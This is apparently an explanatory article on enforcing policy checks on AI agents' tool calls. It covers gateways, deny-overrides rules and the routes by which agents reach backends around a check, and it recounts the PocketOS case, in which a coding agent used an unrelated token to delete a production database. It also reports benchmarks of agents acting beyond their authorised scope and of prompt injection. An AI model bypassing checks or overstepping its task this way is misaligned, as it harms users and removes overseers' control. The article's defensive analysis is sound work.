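# Failures of policy enforcement for AI agents: direct backend access, outdated policies and contradictory rules

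## How a policy check on an agent's action works

An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it, which together act on other systems by calling tools, for example to query a database, send email or move money. The model chooses its actions as it runs, and text it reads can influence those choices, so organisations often put a policy check between the agent and the systems it acts on. A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that define which actions the organisation allows, for whom and under what conditions. The check compares each proposed action with these rules and either allows or blocks it.

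The idea is much older than language models. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and state that none of the underlying security principles is new. They say agents change the number of parties behind a single action, because the person who asked for it, the model that picked it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries it out may all be different. A check can fail even when its own code has no bugs. The agent may reach a system by a route that bypasses the check, the policy may describe a system that has since changed, or rules from separate teams may contradict one another.

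### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can read customers' tickets, look up orders and issue refunds through the payments API, the interface programs use to instruct the payment system. The payments API is a backend, meaning the system on which an action takes effect. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $80 back.

The model reads the ticket, finds order 1182 and produces a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. Here the operation is `issue_refund`, and the arguments are the order number and the dollar amount. No money has moved yet. Normally, an execution layer then dispatches the call to a backend, and the result joins the model's context for the next step (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). The policy check belongs between the model's output and that dispatch.

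In the shop, the company routes tool calls through a separate service called a gateway. The gateway acts as the policy enforcement point, the component that intercepts a request, obtains a decision and carries it out. It holds the refund call and sends a description of it to the policy decision point, which evaluates the description against the policy and returns "allow" or "deny". If the decision is "allow", the gateway forwards the call to the payments API, which refunds $80 to the customer's card. If the decision is "deny", the gateway sends an error to the model, and the payments API never receives the call.

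The decision point needs both facts and rules. In *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), a specification from the industry standards body OASIS, the facts come from a policy information point, which supplies attributes such as who placed order 1182 and whether her bank has already disputed the payment. The rules come from a policy administration point, where people write and maintain them.

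Surapani and colleagues warn that when the surrounding software cannot reliably supply an attribute, the decision may rest on values from the model that the check governs. The shop's gateway should therefore take the customer's identity from the ticketing system and the order's owner from the order database. If it accepted either value from the model, a customer who convinced the model that she owned someone else's order would also get past the check.

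Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol, to discover and call tools that servers offer. In the shop, the payments team runs an MCP server that publishes a tool schema, which describes the arguments that `issue_refund` accepts. The agent reads the schema, and the gateway relays calls between the agent and the server. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built to take actions.

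### The request and the rules

The gateway describes the refund to the decision point as a tuple of four parts, (principal, action, resource, context). The principal is whoever is acting, the resource is the thing acted on, and the context holds everything else that a rule might need:

```
( support-agent,
  issue_refund,
  order 1182,
  { amount: 80, customer: "c-407" } )
```

Surapani and colleagues use a longer tuple, with separate elements for the whole chain of principals from the human down, the scope each one delegated, and evidence of where the content behind the request came from. The shorter tuple can carry the same information in its context if somebody puts it there. A rule can test only what the tuple or the policy information point supplies.

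Two rules are enough for the example. Their notation follows Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.chargeback_open };
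```

The permit rule lets the support agent refund up to $200 on an order that belongs to the customer in the open ticket. The forbid rule blocks every principal from issuing a refund while a chargeback is open. During a chargeback, the customer's bank is already reversing the payment, so a refund would give her the money twice.

Two conventions turn the rules into an answer. Under default deny, the decision point refuses any request that no permit rule matches. Under deny-overrides, one matching prohibition defeats any number of matching permissions. For a request *q*, a set of permit rules *P* and a set of forbid rules *F*, together they give:

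allow(*q*) ⇔ (some *p* in *P* matches *q*) and (no *f* in *F* matches *q*)

The $80 refund on an undisputed order matches only the permit rule, so it is allowed. A $350 refund matches neither rule, so default deny blocks it. An $80 refund on a disputed order matches both rules, so deny-overrides blocks it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny because its mistakes are easier to notice. When a mechanism grants access explicitly, a mistake tends to refuse someone who should have been let in, and that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to admit someone who should have been kept out, which nobody notices in normal use.

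Deny-overrides is more of a choice, since the telecommunications standards body ITU (2006) lists six combining algorithms in its edition of XACML, including permit-overrides and first-applicable. Under permit-overrides, the same two rules would allow the payout on the disputed order. Deny-overrides is attractive because the fraud team can add a prohibition without first reading every permission that other teams have written. Muruaga also evaluates prohibitions on resources first and lets them override all permissions.

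Decision points also need a way to report that they can't reach a permit or deny decision. The OASIS draft of XACML version 4 lists four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. A decision point returns NotApplicable when no rule addresses the request, which is then refused under default deny. It returns Indeterminate when it could not evaluate the request, perhaps because the order database did not respond. The enforcement point must then either fail closed and refuse the refund or fail open and allow it.

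### Prompts, voluntary checks and interposed checks

A company could skip the policy check and write the same limits into the agent's prompt, telling it never to refund more than $200 or refund an order with an open chargeback. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such instructions make violations less likely, but that nothing stops a prohibited refund if the model proposes it anyway. The model may misread the instruction, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads, such as a support ticket, which is called prompt injection.

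Surapani and colleagues consider a failure rate of a few per cent acceptable for the quality of text but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If each malicious ticket independently had a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tickets would be 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

A check that the agent calls voluntarily has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The shop might give its agent a second tool, `check_policy`, connect it to a decision point and instruct the model to call it before every refund. The tool would return correct answers, but `issue_refund` would work even if the model hadn't called it, so enforcement would still depend on the model following its prompt. Checks inside the agent's own process are harder to skip, but Kaptein and colleagues still class them as self-regulation because an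 agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them, and nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent.

An interposed check stands between the agent and the system it acts on, so the refund reaches the payments API only if the gateway forwards it, whatever the model has read or concluded. Muruaga tested a check of this kind by assuming that the model had already given in to the attack and inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In all four domains of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the success rate of attacks that send data to an outsider fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. A further check on whether each action fitted the declared task cut destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The decision itself took 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th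 percentile on an idle machine. Usefulness scores fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings that Muruaga measured.

These results come from the system's own designer and cover less than the shop needs. Muruaga's design checks types of action and leaves other mechanisms to validate individual arguments, such as the size of a refund. The threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the enforcement point, and the inserted calls entered the pipeline that this point guards. The figures therefore show how well the check decides on calls that reach it, but give little evidence of whether an agent could bypass it.

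### Where the enforcement point can stand

A gateway is one of six positions that Surapani and colleagues distinguish. The table applies their comparison to the refund.

| Position of the check | What it can see of the refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | The agent may call tools off the path that the check covers |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and any sub-agents | Works only within one agent framework |
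| In a wrapper around the tool | The tool and its arguments | Blind to side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At the gateway or tool server | The endpoint, the order, the operation and any claims in the access token | May not know the task, or which text prompted the call |
| At the sandbox or operating system | Files, processes and network access | Cannot tell a proper refund from an improper one |
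| In the payments API | The operation and the resource | Often sees only who holds the credential |

A check close to the model has access to the ticket, the conversation and the steps so far, but the agent can more easily avoid it. A check in the payment system is hard to avoid but has little of this information. The payments API can establish that the caller's key permits refunds, but not whether order 1182 belongs to the woman who wrote about the kettle. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the permission systems of the large cloud providers, which can limit the categories of tool that an agent may invoke but do not record which user's task justifies a given call. They recommend several layers, with a gateway that enforces the policy on resources and a last check in the service itself. The shop's gateway can do somewhat better than the table suggests, because the company has connected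 it to the ticketing system.

### Complete mediation

All of this assumes that refunds go through the check. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic statement of that requirement. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. According to the report, the mechanism that implements the monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

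The panel applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But user programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check was between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long, far too many for anyone to verify.

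Anderson concluded from this that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. In the shop, a nightly script that issues refunds directly through the payments API is such a program, even if its author considered it routine maintenance. The second volume of Anderson's study applies the check to all programs, including the operating system.

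Saltzer and Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that every access to a protected resource must be checked. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, because engineers are most inclined to switch checks off at those times. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, since someone must update the stored decision whenever the underlying permissions change. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to language-model agents and stresses that the check must cover every attempt, not only the first. The shop must therefore check each refund rather than approve the agent once in the morning and trust it until the evening.

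Current guidance describes much the same design in newer terms. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approach to networks in which a request is not trusted merely because it comes from inside. According to a summary by the software company Tetrate, the decision point consists of a policy engine, which decides, and a policy administrator, while enforcement points sit in the data plane, which carries the applications' own traffic. The administrator opens or closes the path between the requester and the resource by instructing the enforcement point, according to ColorTokens' *Zero Trust Architecture*. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* argues that splitting the decision point in two adds nothing. The split makes little difference when the request is for a refund.

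ColorTokens describes the enforcement point as enabling, monitoring and terminating connections. A check on an agent has to decide on each call instead, because a single connection to the payments API can carry both an $80 refund and an $8,000 one.

The shop's check depends on three conditions. First, every refund must go through the gateway, but the agent can bypass it if its process also holds a payments key that works without the gateway. Second, the policy must match the current system. If the payments team starts counting amounts in cents, a limit of 200 means two dollars. Third, the rules must not contradict each other. If the sales team promises loyal customers an immediate refund and the fraud team forbids refunds in the first week, deny-overrides refuses the refund, which may not be what the company would have chosen. The three failures look different in the gateway's log. A refund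 that bypassed the gateway leaves no entry, an outdated limit leaves a normal-looking decision based on a wrong number, and a contradiction leaves a decision that one of the two teams would call a mistake.

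## How agents reach a backend without passing the check

A gateway can refuse only the calls that reach it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent and applies a policy that the agent can neither read nor change, but concedes that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) adds a gate to existing agent frameworks. It assumes complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through the gate, because an agent can bypass the gate with a single tool that a developer forgot to connect to it. In the shop, the gateway could decide every `issue_refund` call correctly, but the agent could still bypass it if it also had a web tool, a staff login and an old payments key.

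### A path and an authority

Direct access means an action that reaches a backend without passing the policy decision point. To refund a customer this way, the agent needs a path to the payments API that avoids the gateway, such as a network connection, a command-line program or another process that will pass the request on. It also needs an authority that the payments API accepts. This is usually a key, but it can be a browser session that is already logged in, or merely a place on the company's network if the backend trusts everything there. For an effect *e*, such as a refund on order 1182:

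direct access to *e* is possible ⇔ the agent has some path *p* and some authority *a* such that *p* reaches the backend without passing the decision point, and the backend accepts *a* for *e* on *p*

An agent needs both a credential and network access to reach a backend directly, so removing either one closes the route. The usual remedies are therefore credential brokers, which keep secrets away from the agent, and egress control, which limits the network destinations its process can reach. Agents often gain the credential and the network access at different times. One team may open the network so that the agent can read the payment provider's documentation, and months later a developer may leave a key in a settings file. Neither change creates a route by itself, so someone reviewing either one alone could reasonably approve it.

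*AID-Guard* (2026) is a design for authorising what agents do. Its guarantee applies only if the deployer declares every credential, endpoint, process and network socket that can produce a protected effect, and sends each such path through the guarded adapter or an equivalent check. The evaluation included a comparison without the guard, which used a credential and a network path that the agent could not reach. If the agent had been able to use them, the guarantee would not have applied, even with the guard's code unchanged.

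An agent often has more authority than its task requires. Millstone (2026) writes in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent with a person's credential inherits that person's access but not the way the person normally uses it. A support worker who can open any customer's record will open the few she needs, whereas an agent can read all of them, and the credential authorizes every one of those requests. Coding agents are an extreme case. They run shell commands and install packages on a developer's machine, so each tool call carries the developer's authority (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026).

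The backend may still check an agent that bypasses the gateway. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which deals with agents that manage Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), repeats some of the gateway's rules in the cluster's own API server. The shop's payments API has no second copy of the rules, so an agent that reaches it without going through the gateway avoids the whole policy.

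### Four kinds of route

The routes differ in how they come about, and therefore in who is likely to notice them.

| Cause of the route | Path around the gateway | Authority the backend accepts | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools that overlap with the governed ones | The agent software's own shell, file or web tool | Whatever the agent's process already holds | A web tool that can reach the payments API |
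| Credentials within the agent's reach | Any open connection to the backend | A key in a file, a setting or a conversation | A payments key in the folder where the agent saves attachments |
| A second interface to the same backend | A command line, a web page or an older API | The same account, or a session already logged in | The staff refund page |
| A helper agent or service account with its own rights | A request to the helper | The helper's credentials | A billing agent that may refund any amount |

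**Built-in tools.** An agent runtime is the program that calls the model in a loop and executes its tool calls. Runtimes often come with tools for shell commands, files and the web, and these remain available after a company connects a gateway unless somebody disables them. Kodathala tested two runtimes end to end with a gateway connected and their built-in shell, file and web tools still enabled. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action without calling the gateway.

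Kodathala does not say how many runs the test included, which runtimes it used or what the action was, so the test shows that the bypass happens with working software but not how often. The bypass may not have been deliberate, because two tools could do the job and nothing required the model to use the governed one.

The test also limits what a company can conclude from the paper's main result. In that experiment, the gateway stopped every dangerous call from 15 models, but every call they produced went through the policy engine. Kodathala accepts that a runtime with its own overlapping tools can act without consulting the gateway, and makes the deployer responsible for closing that gap. The gateway's default mode adds another difficulty because it returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to carry out the call. A runtime that carries out refunds itself must be able to reach the payments API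 and hold a credential the API accepts, so the agent's software already has what it needs to call the API directly.

A software defect can also create overlapping tools. OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime with configurable lists of allowed and denied tools. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions before 2026.4.20 let an attacker with local access to the agent add restricted tools after the policy filter had run. These tools came from extensions bundled with OpenClaw. They bypassed the deny lists, owner-only restrictions and sandbox policies, and inspecting the configuration would not have revealed the problem.

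**Credentials within reach.** A file that an agent opens during a task may also contain a key the task doesn't require. According to OpenClaw's documentation, most runtimes keep the agent's loop, credentials and shell in a single process under one operating-system user. The page promotes OpenClaw's own separation of these parts, but the arrangement it describes is fairly common. Under that arrangement, any tool that can read files can probably read the keys too.

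*SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that exceed their instructions, includes an example with no attacker. The task was only to migrate an old database to a new schema. All four combinations of agent and model in the example leaked production credentials, although they could have done the task using environment variables, named settings that a program reads when it runs, to refer to the credentials. Once a credential is in the model's context, the agent can use it with any tool that reaches the backend.

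Many backends accept the same instruction through several interfaces. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may grant read access to a code repository. The company has put a check on the graphical dialog, but an equivalent command reaches the same stored data through a handler that nobody registered with the check. The paper's reference deployment has 60 routes across five interfaces to 12 kinds of effect, an average of five routes per effect.

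Putting the same policy on every interface helps, but the interfaces may still interpret a request differently. Zhu and Wang warn that an agent might get approval in the graphical interface and reuse it on an API with different defaults. Suppose the shop's refund page fills in the price of the broken item when the amount is blank, while the API fills in the total of the order. An approval for a blank amount would then allow an $80 refund through the page but perhaps several hundred dollars through the API.

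Hiding a tool is even weaker. Zhu and Wang cite work by Li and colleagues on MCP servers that show each client only the tools it may use. If the server filters the list but does not check the calls, a scripted client can still call a hidden tool. They also cite a benchmark, HarnessSecurity-Bench, in which agents could still execute an action through permitted tools after its native command was restricted. The rule therefore has to apply to the effect rather than to the name of a command. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) defines an action as closed only if the system governs or denies every available path with an equivalent effect. A defender can test this condition on a graph of the deployment.

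**Other agents with their own permissions.** Suppose the shop also runs a billing agent that corrects invoices through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. That account may refund any amount. The support agent's own rule stops it from refunding $350, but it can ask the billing agent to do so. If the billing agent calls the payments API directly, no decision point evaluates the refund. If it goes through the gateway, the request names the billing agent as the principal, so the support agent's $200 limit does not apply. The refund bypasses the limit in both cases, although only the first involves direct access in the strict sense.

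Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, where a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The helper can be another language model or an ordinary program, such as a nightly refund script that works from a list the support agent can edit.

In some systems the agent may be able to create the helper itself. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (March 2026) describes an OpenClaw gateway that offered a restricted set of tools over the web. By default, the gateway did not block the tools that start new agent sessions or send messages to existing ones, so a caller with access to it could create or control other agents. Some clients also approved requests for risky tools with too little user involvement. According to the advisory, the danger is limited to misconfigured or exposed deployments. Permission to start an agent can therefore amount to permission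 for everything that agent may do.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case of an agent damaging a live system by a direct route involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent from Cursor deleted the PocketOS production database on 24 April 2026 while working on a task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. The agent was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

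In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the unit of storage that held the database. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest of the four levels that Railway offers. The API's contract had always been "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something. Deployment scripts relied on that contract, and the API handled the agent's request as it would have handled a script's.

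Railway's web dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab describes the endpoint that the agent called as a legacy one that skipped the protections built elsewhere. The PocketOS incident therefore involved two of the routes above, a credential the agent could reach and a second interface with weaker safeguards.

Most of what is known about the agent's conduct before the deletion comes from Crane, the founder of PocketOS. In his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he says that the agent met a credential mismatch in staging and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume. He says that it then looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. According to Crane, he had created this token only to add and remove custom domain names, and the deletion took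 nine seconds. Railway agrees that the token was on the machine and that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but does not explain how it knows the latter. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* attributes the detail about the unrelated file to Crane.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because Crane had just asked it to explain a disaster, and Live Science cautions that agents can be sycophantic and that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of source code, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though a cautious person would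 extend it to a database.

The two companies disagree about how far a customer could limit a token. According to Crane, Railway offered no way to limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that Railway has tokens for a single workspace and for a single project, and that a customer can narrow a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab blames a creation process that did not make the right choice obvious. The companies may disagree less about limits by operation, since Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf. An agent with a project token for the live system might therefore still have been able to delete the database, even if Crane had created the token only to manage domain names.

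The lasting damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway had separate off-site backups and restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. By then, according to Crane, rental companies had spent a Saturday without records for customers who came to collect cars.

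No policy decision point stood between this agent and the database. Railway's API confirmed that the token was valid, but nothing checked whether the deletion fit the task or whether the volume was in production. The PocketOS safety rules were only text for the model to read. Crane complains that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but his post does not establish whether any of them examined this one. The case therefore shows what an agent can do through an unguarded interface, but it is not evidence that an agent evaded a working gateway or that a gateway made a wrong decision.

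In response to the deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Because this safeguard is in the backend, it helps whichever route the agent takes and whoever holds the token. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server for agents, because it issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools, but overstates the protection in saying that these make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent with an old token on disk doesn't need the server, and Railway was already promoting it the day before the deletion, according to Crane.

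### Three reasons an agent takes a direct route

An agent may take a direct route while trying to finish an ordinary task, or because instructions planted in its input tell it to. Developers' shortcuts work differently, since they mostly explain why the route is there at all. The chance of direct access is a product:

P(direct access) = P(a route is open) × P(the agent takes it, given that it is open)

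Shortcuts mainly make it more likely that an open route to the backend exists, while ordinary task-solving and injected instructions make the agent more likely to use it. In the PocketOS case, a token with broad permissions left on disk opened the route. According to Crane, the agent used it because it was trying to fix a staging problem. Neither company suggests that the incident was an attack.

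Researchers have measured task-solving most directly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent "overeager" if it takes actions outside its authorised scope on a harmless request that it could have completed within that scope. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so the agent has to infer the boundary. The paper's benchmark has 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate of overeager behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. The review suggests that the agent was relying on that sentence rather than inferring the limits from the task.

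Agents also took unrequested actions substantially more often in Claude Code and two other products that let the model continue on its own than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

*SNARE* found a similar level in a larger test. Over 10,000 runs with four agents and five models, 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. Its scenarios were built to draw out this behaviour, so a company should not expect the same rate in daily use. Both benchmarks count any action outside the task, not only those that reach a backend around a check, and they test coding agents with shell access. A support agent whose only tool is `issue_refund` would have far fewer ways to exceed its task.

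Results for injected instructions vary greatly with the attack and the model. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios adapted from a study of real agents, ran each scenario five times, and counted the scenarios in which a model attempted the dangerous call at least once. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, the count ranged from zero to five. It was five for the cheapest model and four for the most expensive, so more expensive models were not reliably more resistant.

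In Kodathala's tests on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, by contrast, no attack succeeded against either of two models, even without a defence. Each model faced 20 pairings of task and attack. With the gateway in place, the models still made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all of them. These experiments measure how often a model makes a dangerous call, but not how often it sends that call around a gateway, which would also depend on the tools and credentials available to it.

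An attacker may not need to bypass the check if the developer never installed one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the default behaviour of the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. Each controls which tools the model can see and what form the arguments must take, but leaves the developer to add any check on whether a particular call is authorised. In a demonstration, a real framework carried out an unauthorised payout against a simulated backend. The identical call failed with a policy check in front of the tool. A developer who follows the shortest path through the documentation could build the shop's refund agent with no decision point in it.

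Other shortcuts leave credentials exposed or give them more access than the agent needs. Railway admitted that its token process made account-wide access the easiest option. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agent servers exposed to the internet, where an outsider could read the complete configuration file, including every credential the agent used. O'Reilly, who reported the problem, said a cursory search had found hundreds of these servers. Some developers also create workarounds after a check has refused legitimate work.

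Little is known about how common such shortcuts are. The count of exposed servers can't be turned into a rate, because that account doesn't include the number of servers that were properly closed. Kodathala cites a 2026 survey in which 88 per cent of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the previous year, but the figure includes suspected incidents and doesn't separate direct access from other incidents. A company can't estimate its own exposure from these numbers, so it has to find out which keys, interfaces and helpers its agents can reach.

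## Removing the direct routes

A company can close direct routes to the backend in the agent's software, in the network around it, in the way it stores credentials, or in the backend itself. Kodathala ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest: a scan for overlapping tools, a network whose only exit is the gateway, and a credential broker. A backend that accepts changes only from the broker goes further, because it rejects changes made with a key the company forgot to revoke.

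### Scanning the configuration

The scan is a command-line program that reads the configuration files of common agent runtimes. It fails if a configuration connects the gateway but leaves the runtime's own shell, file or web tools enabled. In the shop, it would flag the web tool that can reach the payments API. The scan targets the bypass that Kodathala saw in two runtimes.

The program only reports the problem, so somebody has to fix it. Kodathala recommends running it in continuous integration, the automated checks that software goes through before release, because a single scan at set-up would miss a tool that a developer enables a month later.

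The scan is reliable only if the configuration files describe the tools the agent actually has. They did not always do so under the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-44998, which let restricted tools appear after the policy filter had run. The scan also does not address a payments key in a folder, the staff refund page or the billing agent. Kodathala tested the program on the two easiest cases, and it passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with overlapping tools.

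### Closing the network

Kodathala's next remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and to block its access to the host machine's files. Even if the web tool is still enabled, its requests cannot reach the payments API. A key that the agent found in a support ticket is also of little use, because the agent has no direct connection to the API over which to use it.

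This works only if the internal network contains nothing else that can issue refunds. If the billing agent is on the same network, the support agent can still request a $350 refund from it. The gateway, as the only exit from the network, must also block traffic it has not authorised. Otherwise the support agent could use it to reach any external system.

The model may need an exception. If an outside company hosts it, the agent's software has to reach that company's servers at every step. *Stop Means Stop* describes tests of five agent frameworks on a network with no outside connection, but the tests used scripts in place of models, and the scripts needed no internet access. In production, the shop would have to run the model on its own network or allow a second destination. The agent can also send customer data to any destination that accepts text.

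### Wrapper code and the operating system

Developers often try to enforce the check in code instead, by wrapping each tool function so that it runs only after the gateway approves the call. This is easy to add and works on any operating system, but it depends on developers remembering to wrap every tool.

Suppose a developer adds a tool that sends vouchers and forgets the wrapper. If wrappers are the only enforcement, the tool sends vouchers unchecked, so the mistake fails open. If the operating system also blocks every connection except the one to the gateway, the tool produces an error the first time anyone uses it, so the mistake fails closed and the developer can see that the tool needs fixing.

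*Stop Means Stop* recommends enforcement by the operating system wherever it is available. The table follows the paper's order of preference and ends with a filter that complements the network controls.

| Method | What it covers | What happens to a forgotten tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel filter on network calls | Connections and messages to any address except the gateway's | The connection fails with an error | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
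| Private network containing only the gateway | All network traffic from the agent's process | The connection fails with an error | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| Wrapper code plus a program that looks for unwrapped calls | Wrapped tools, and direct calls that the program recognises | The program may warn the developer | Calls chosen at run time and code inside third-party libraries |
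| Wrapper code alone | Every tool that a developer has wrapped | It runs unchecked | Anything a developer forgets |
| System-call filter, added to a network control | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | The operation fails with an error | Privilege escalation and flaws in the kernel |

Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a connection or write a file. The preferred method uses a mechanism called eBPF to load a small program into the Linux kernel. This program checks each attempt by the agent's processes to connect or send a message, over IPv4 or IPv6, and blocks any address except the gateway's. The private network gives similar protection, but it requires more changes to the deployment because it isolates the process completely.

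Neither network method stops an agent from acting through a file. If the nightly refund script reads its instructions from a shared folder, the agent can issue a refund by editing a file there, without opening a connection. To close such routes, the paper adds a filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The filter stopped an unwrapped test tool from writing a file, opening a local socket and creating shared memory, all of which it could do when unconfined. A tool that legitimately saves files needs a finer rule. Landlock, a Linux feature, can allow writes in one working folder and refuse them elsewhere.

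These tests show that the kernel blocks the channels the researcher tried, but they do not cover a tool that gains administrator rights or exploits a kernel flaw. The operating system can only force calls to go through the gateway, which must then decide whether to allow them. The same paper found that approval gates inside agent frameworks can let a parallel action run while a person is still deciding, which is another reason to put the check outside the framework.

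### One refund through a credential broker

A credential broker takes away the agent's authority to use the direct route to the backend but leaves the route in place. In Kodathala's design, the gateway is also the broker. Only the gateway holds the secrets, and the agent refers to them by name. Under this design, the $80 refund for the broken kettle takes five steps.

1. The agent sends the gateway an `issue_refund` call for order 1182 and $80. Where the payments key would go, the call contains only a placeholder, `PAYMENTS_KEY`.
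2. The gateway consults the decision point, which applies the two refund rules and answers "allow".
3. The gateway looks up `PAYMENTS_KEY` in its own store and inserts the real key into the outgoing call.
4. The payments API receives the call from the gateway, checks the key and refunds $80. The gateway returns the confirmation to the agent without the key.
5. The gateway's log holds the decision, which Kodathala's design writes before the call goes out, and the result.

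If the decision at step 2 is "deny", the gateway never looks up the key. The gateway has to make the call itself in this arrangement, so the company must use an optional forwarding mode instead of Kodathala's default mode.

Kodathala's gateway also ties each call to a person. Every user signs messages with a secret key, and a tool call must cite the latest signed message in its session. Text in a document therefore carries no authority, even if it is written as if it came from the owner. The signature does not help against an attack that works under the current user's own permissions, where only the limits on arguments and call rates remain.

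The log is harder to falsify than an ordinary one. Each entry includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks every later link. Somebody who can rewrite the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so Kodathala advises companies to also store the latest hash somewhere else.

An agent without the key can do little with a leftover network path. Suppose the shop forgot to close the web tool's connection to the payments API. The agent can send a refund request through it, but the only credential it can attach is the word `PAYMENTS_KEY`, which the API rejects. If all the interfaces to a backend require the same key, moving that key out of the agent's reach stops the agent from using any of them directly.

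Some backends accept a logged-in browser session or a connection from the company's network instead of a key, and a broker does not close those routes. An agent with an open network path can also send customer records to an outsider's server, which will accept them from anyone. A company worried about leaks therefore needs egress control even if it has a broker.

The broker must also keep the secret from returning to the agent. In the shop, it should insert the payments key only into calls to the payments API. If the agent could choose the address, a planted instruction could send the real key to an attacker. Some services repeat parts of a request when they reject it, so the broker should also check error messages for the key before passing them to the agent.

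Old copies of a key are the most likely gap. A broker would not have protected PocketOS while the account-wide token remained on the developer's machine. Moving a key to the broker therefore requires issuing a new key and revoking the old one, because a copy left in a settings file would still work. Kodathala's published experiments do not measure how often an agent gets around the broker or the closed network, so the case for both rests mainly on their design.

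### A backend that accepts changes only from the broker

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) deals with forgotten credentials by changing what the backend accepts. The paper covers agents that manage cloud infrastructure, for example by opening a port in a firewall. An admission service examines the proposed change and signs a certificate for it. The broker then checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked or used the certificate, and that the system has not changed too much since the approval. It obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change only if these checks pass.

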